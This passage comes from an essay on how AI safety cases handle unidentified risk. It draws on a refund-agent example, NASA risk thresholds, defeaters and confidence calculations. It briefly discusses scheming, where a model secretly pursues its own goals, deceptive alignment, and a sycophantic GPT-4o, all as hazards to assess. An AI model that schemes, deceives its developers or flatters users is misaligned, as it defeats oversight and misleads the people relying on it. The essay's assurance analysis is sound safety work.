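### Proving one claim and announcing another

A common mistake is to treat proof of the per-risk claim as proof of the safety claim. The shop might write that "all identified risks are within limits, so the agent is safe". The identified risks are within limits, but it doesn't follow that the agent is safe.

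The vocabulary of safety standards makes this mistake easy. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines "safety" as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, a definition that covers unidentified risk. But its explanation of "safe" covers only recognised hazards, so the refund agent could count as safe while thieves emptied customers' accounts. The guide advises avoiding both words where possible and describing what the product does, as in "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The shop could follow this advice by advertising an agent that can't refund more than the order price.

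*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample argument that a system is acceptable for deployment because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. If the score covers only listed risks, unlisted risks that add another 0.07 would raise the total to the threshold.

A similar gap appears in a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind used this one to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, spent about a day a week for three months reviewing it.

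The reviewers found that the main claim of DeepMind's case was much broader than the risks it considered. It was unclear, for example, whether the case covered harm from honest mistakes. They also doubted its premise that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, without any concealment, after a faulty software update sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. The reviewers praised the case's clarity but couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had published it only as research.

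Many developers haven't shown that even individual risks stay within tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they show that their capability thresholds and safeguards keep residual risk within their stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, and half the companies scored 10% or less. Some companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their frameworks.

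AI has no settled method for establishing the total-risk claim. Ziosi and colleagues call the acceptance of overall risk "underdeveloped" and find little research on whether older ways of combining risks work for frontier models. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. If only the total counted, a developer could use low risks elsewhere to offset a serious chance that the system helps someone build a weapon. Requiring both the per-risk claim and the total-risk claim is safer.

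### Who sets the allowance?

*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) divides the total-risk claim into two parts. The first is that the known risk is within a limit, and the second is that the limit is low enough to leave room for unknown and underappreciated risks. The limit is the tolerable total minus the allowance for those risks. For the shop, that is $400,000 − $150,000 = $250,000, so the $150,000 of known risk in the register is within the limit.

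In this scheme, the organisation that provides the spacecraft must prove that the known risk is within the limit, and the NASA programme above it must justify the limit. This division is valuable because the people who want to launch don't choose their own limit, whereas AI developers usually do both jobs.

When engineers discover a new risk, they add it to the known total without automatically reducing the allowance. If the shop discovers the account thefts, its known risk rises to $250,000 and reaches the limit. The rule is sensible because a search that missed $100,000 of thefts has probably missed other risks too.

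Dezfuli and colleagues also require a system to be as safe as reasonably practicable, even if its risk is already well below the threshold. The shop should therefore adopt an easy precaution, such as issuing refunds only to the original card, even if the system would pass without it.

### How a safety case handles doubt about completeness

A safety case can't prove that a list of risks is complete. Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on a safety case may therefore create a false sense of safety. But a good safety case makes this doubt visible, so reviewers can judge how much it matters.

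The developer can start by stating its assumptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a "completeness claim" wherever a step assumes that the developer has found all the relevant cases. To get from the per-risk claim to the safety claim, the shop would have to write that its agent has no significant risks besides the three on the list, which nobody could prove. For the total-risk claim, it only needs to write that the risks it has missed cost less than $250,000 a year, which it can test with audits and a trial.

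The safety case should also record objections, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe a claim is false, from an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt it. An audit that found $300,000 of unexplained payments would rebut the shop's claim about missed risks. Nobody from the warehouse attended the workshop, which undercuts the claim without showing it is false.

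Doubts about completeness are mostly undercutting, so a developer can easily dismiss them. Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply, makes this harder because an unresolved objection leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the argument. The shop would have to consult the warehouse manager or explain why the remaining doubt is minor. Google DeepMind listed several objections to its own case, but the outside reviewers found that it neither estimated the risks these objections represented nor explained why those risks were acceptable.

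People who build a system usually want its safety case to succeed, which makes them poor at finding objections. Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore recommend giving other people, inside and outside the company, the job of finding flaws in the argument. They cite an external review of a missile defence system in which the reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

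A vague worry can be useful too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person who approves a system record what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. It treats unease as a clue to an objection that nobody has written down. Such a record could have included the unease of the OpenAI testers who felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o was slightly off. So far, the method has been tried only on paper, including on a case about a fictional robotics company, and nobody has checked whether its tests measure understanding.

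#### How confident should the developer be?

Confidence in a safety case is different from the probability stated in its main claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will probably be sunny. The word "probably" is part of her forecast, and her record shows how far to trust the forecast.

Researchers tried to calculate confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve, particularly for judgements about the future. Several different arguments for the same conclusion could make the 95% easier to reach.

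If one of the seven components is the claim that the list of risks is complete, it can largely determine the overall confidence. With 99.9% confidence in the other six and 80% confidence that the list is complete, overall confidence is just under 80%. More tests of the listed risks could raise it by less than one percentage point.

#### When does the case lapse?

A safety case also needs an end date and conditions that would end it sooner. The outside reviewers pointed out that the case relied on Google DeepMind's models lacking certain abilities, some of which the company was working to add. They wanted an explanation of what observed behaviour would make the case invalid.

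The shop could let its case lapse after three months, or earlier if the supplier changes the model or the shop starts selling gift cards. It could also end the case if it estimates from audits that unlisted causes lead to more than $12,500 a month (a twelfth of its yearly allowance) in wrongful payments. The account thefts and double payments cost about $20,800 a month. If the shop audits enough refunds to measure this, it will have to withdraw the total-risk claim.

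### A worked example with two hazards

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for frontier AI with those in older industries, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965. It mainly criticizes AI researchers' tendency to argue that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they rely on decisions made throughout the design. This matters for unidentified risk because careful design can prevent failures that no test covers.

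Feakins and colleagues treat residual risk as the risk that developers can't design out. Regulators, users, developers and others affected have to decide how much of it they will tolerate. The developer documents everything it did to reduce the risk, and a "risk owner" then accepts what remains or commits more resources.

Their worked example is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

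1. The model learned about such weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to clean completely.
2. The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this works imperfectly.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. The risk owner may then accept that the human feedback has made the model more sycophantic.

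The last step is useful because it records a risk that the treatment created. But the example includes neither the amount of weapons risk left nor the limit it has to meet, so by itself it supports only the claim that the treatment reduced the risk.

Feakins and colleagues also sketch a full safety case. Its main claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which they support with controls for two identified hazards: help with weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. They acknowledge that many other hazards are possible. A finished case would need another branch to show that these add little risk. Since nobody can list them all, that branch would have to rely on evidence that applies whatever the cause of harm, such as strict limits on what the system can access.

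### Limited, justified and open to revision

A different proposal starts from the view that some failures are inevitable. In *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues write about robots that keep learning after release, so designers can't foresee everything the robots will do. They argue that nobody can align such robots perfectly with human values, and that the remaining risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions.

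There must be credible limits on the harm that the residual risk could cause. This depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether they can recover, and whether small harms add up. The decision to tolerate the risk must also be publicly justified, taking into account who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress. Finally, the judgement must be open to revision, because conditions can change. For example, playground equipment has begun to burn children as the climate gets hotter.

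Van Lier and colleagues say that people must identify a risk before they can limit it, justify it or revise their judgement of it. They also concede that experts will miss some possible incidents. Read strictly, the three conditions therefore don't cover unidentified risk, but each can be extended to cover some of it.

A limit on harm can work even when nobody knows what would cause the harm. People know the physical limits of a dog's body even if they can't predict everything it will do, and van Lier and colleagues want robots to be predictable in the same way. A robot with weak motors can't crush somebody's hand, whatever it learns. The shop gets a similar limit by paying refunds from an account with no overdraft. An AI agent with broad access to computer systems has few such limits, and van Lier and colleagues leave open how their framework would apply to systems based on language models.

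The shop can't justify the account thefts to its customers before it knows about them, but it can justify its allowance by explaining how it searched for risks and why it thinks the agent is worth the uncertainty. It can also promise to compensate customers for any wrongful loss, because it can do so without naming a cause. It has promised the couriers nothing, so it doesn't meet this condition for them.

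Revision suits unidentified risk best. Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in organisations such as museums and hospitals, where several people can oversee them, before allowing them into homes. But revision helps only if somebody notices the harm in time. The three conditions can therefore cover unidentified risks if they emerge slowly and cause limited harm for which victims can get redress, but they cannot cover a sudden catastrophe.

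### Is an allowance for the unknown arbitrary?

The managers based their allowance of $150,000 on one earlier payment system. If they had doubled it, the total would have been $450,000 and the agent would have failed. A critic can fairly object that the person who sets the allowance decides the result. A new kind of AI system may have no comparable record, so an opponent could demand an allowance so large that no system would pass, even one that would replace something more dangerous.

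The managers can avoid part of this problem by calculating how large the unlisted risk would have to be to change their decision. That amount is $250,000, or about 1.7 times the listed risk, and they can find it without guessing the unlisted risk's actual size. They can then use a sample of audited refunds to check whether losses that large are plausible. If the listed risks had cost only $10,000 a year, the unlisted ones would have to be 39 times as large to change the decision, so the exact allowance would matter much less.

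Whoever sets the allowance should state in advance what evidence would lower it. At NASA, the margin can shrink as a spacecraft gains flight experience. An allowance that no evidence could lower would amount to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

The objection is stronger for rare disasters, because neither past records nor a short trial can show how large the allowance should be. The chosen number then mostly reflects how cautious somebody wants to be, and this should be stated in the safety case.

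### Is it enough to be no worse than existing practice?

Comparing the agent with employees can sometimes replace an allowance for unlisted risk. Suppose the shop assigns refunds at random to the agent or to an employee, and auditors find that the agent wrongly pays out an average of $4 per refund, while employees wrongly pay out $6. Both figures include losses from every cause the auditors can detect, listed or not. For frequent losses, this comparison is better evidence than an estimate of unlisted risk.

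European transport regulation uses a similar principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models that anyone can download. Such a model adds little risk if it only offers abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

But auditors can't compare disasters that haven't happened yet. One flaw in the agent could affect every refund on the same day, whereas a dishonest employee can misdirect only the refunds she handles. According to the same framework, a comparison at release also doesn't settle how much harm a downloadable model could do later, because users can retrain it and weaken its safeguards.

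The choice of baseline causes further problems. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers compare a model with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every release passed its comparison.

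*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. Comparison with a fixed baseline can be good evidence for the claim about total risk, but someone still has to set a limit on the total.

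### Can any allowance be enough for a catastrophe?

When the potential harm is catastrophic, the chance that a safety argument is wrong can be much larger than the risk it calculates. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million per year. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in 1,000, the overall chance is about one in 90,000. That is eleven times the original estimate, mostly because the argument might be unsound. The one in 1,000 is also a guess, and a larger allowance for error would be another guess. The critic concludes that no allowance can justify taking the risk.

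Feakins and colleagues add that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest using the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") to deal with this. But ALARP lets a developer stop adding precautions only when the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the harm, and no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the developer could never stop.

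Treating the harm as infinite can also make it impossible to choose between options. Keeping a system off the market may carry a small chance of catastrophe too, for example if the system would have helped to stop a pandemic. Releasing the system and withholding it would then both have infinite expected harm. A more useful approach is to treat the harm as extremely large and set a limit on its probability. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation does this for deaths. It treats a risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

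Setting a limit doesn't provide evidence that a system meets it. If a developer can't rule out a catastrophe from causes it hasn't listed, and can't test for one safely, the objection holds for that version of the system. The developer can restrict the system so that it can cause fewer catastrophes, for example by denying it access to laboratory equipment, and then try to make the total-risk claim for the restricted version. A government might still allow the unrestricted version because it expects great benefits, but it would be accepting a risk of unknown size and shouldn't call the system safe enough.
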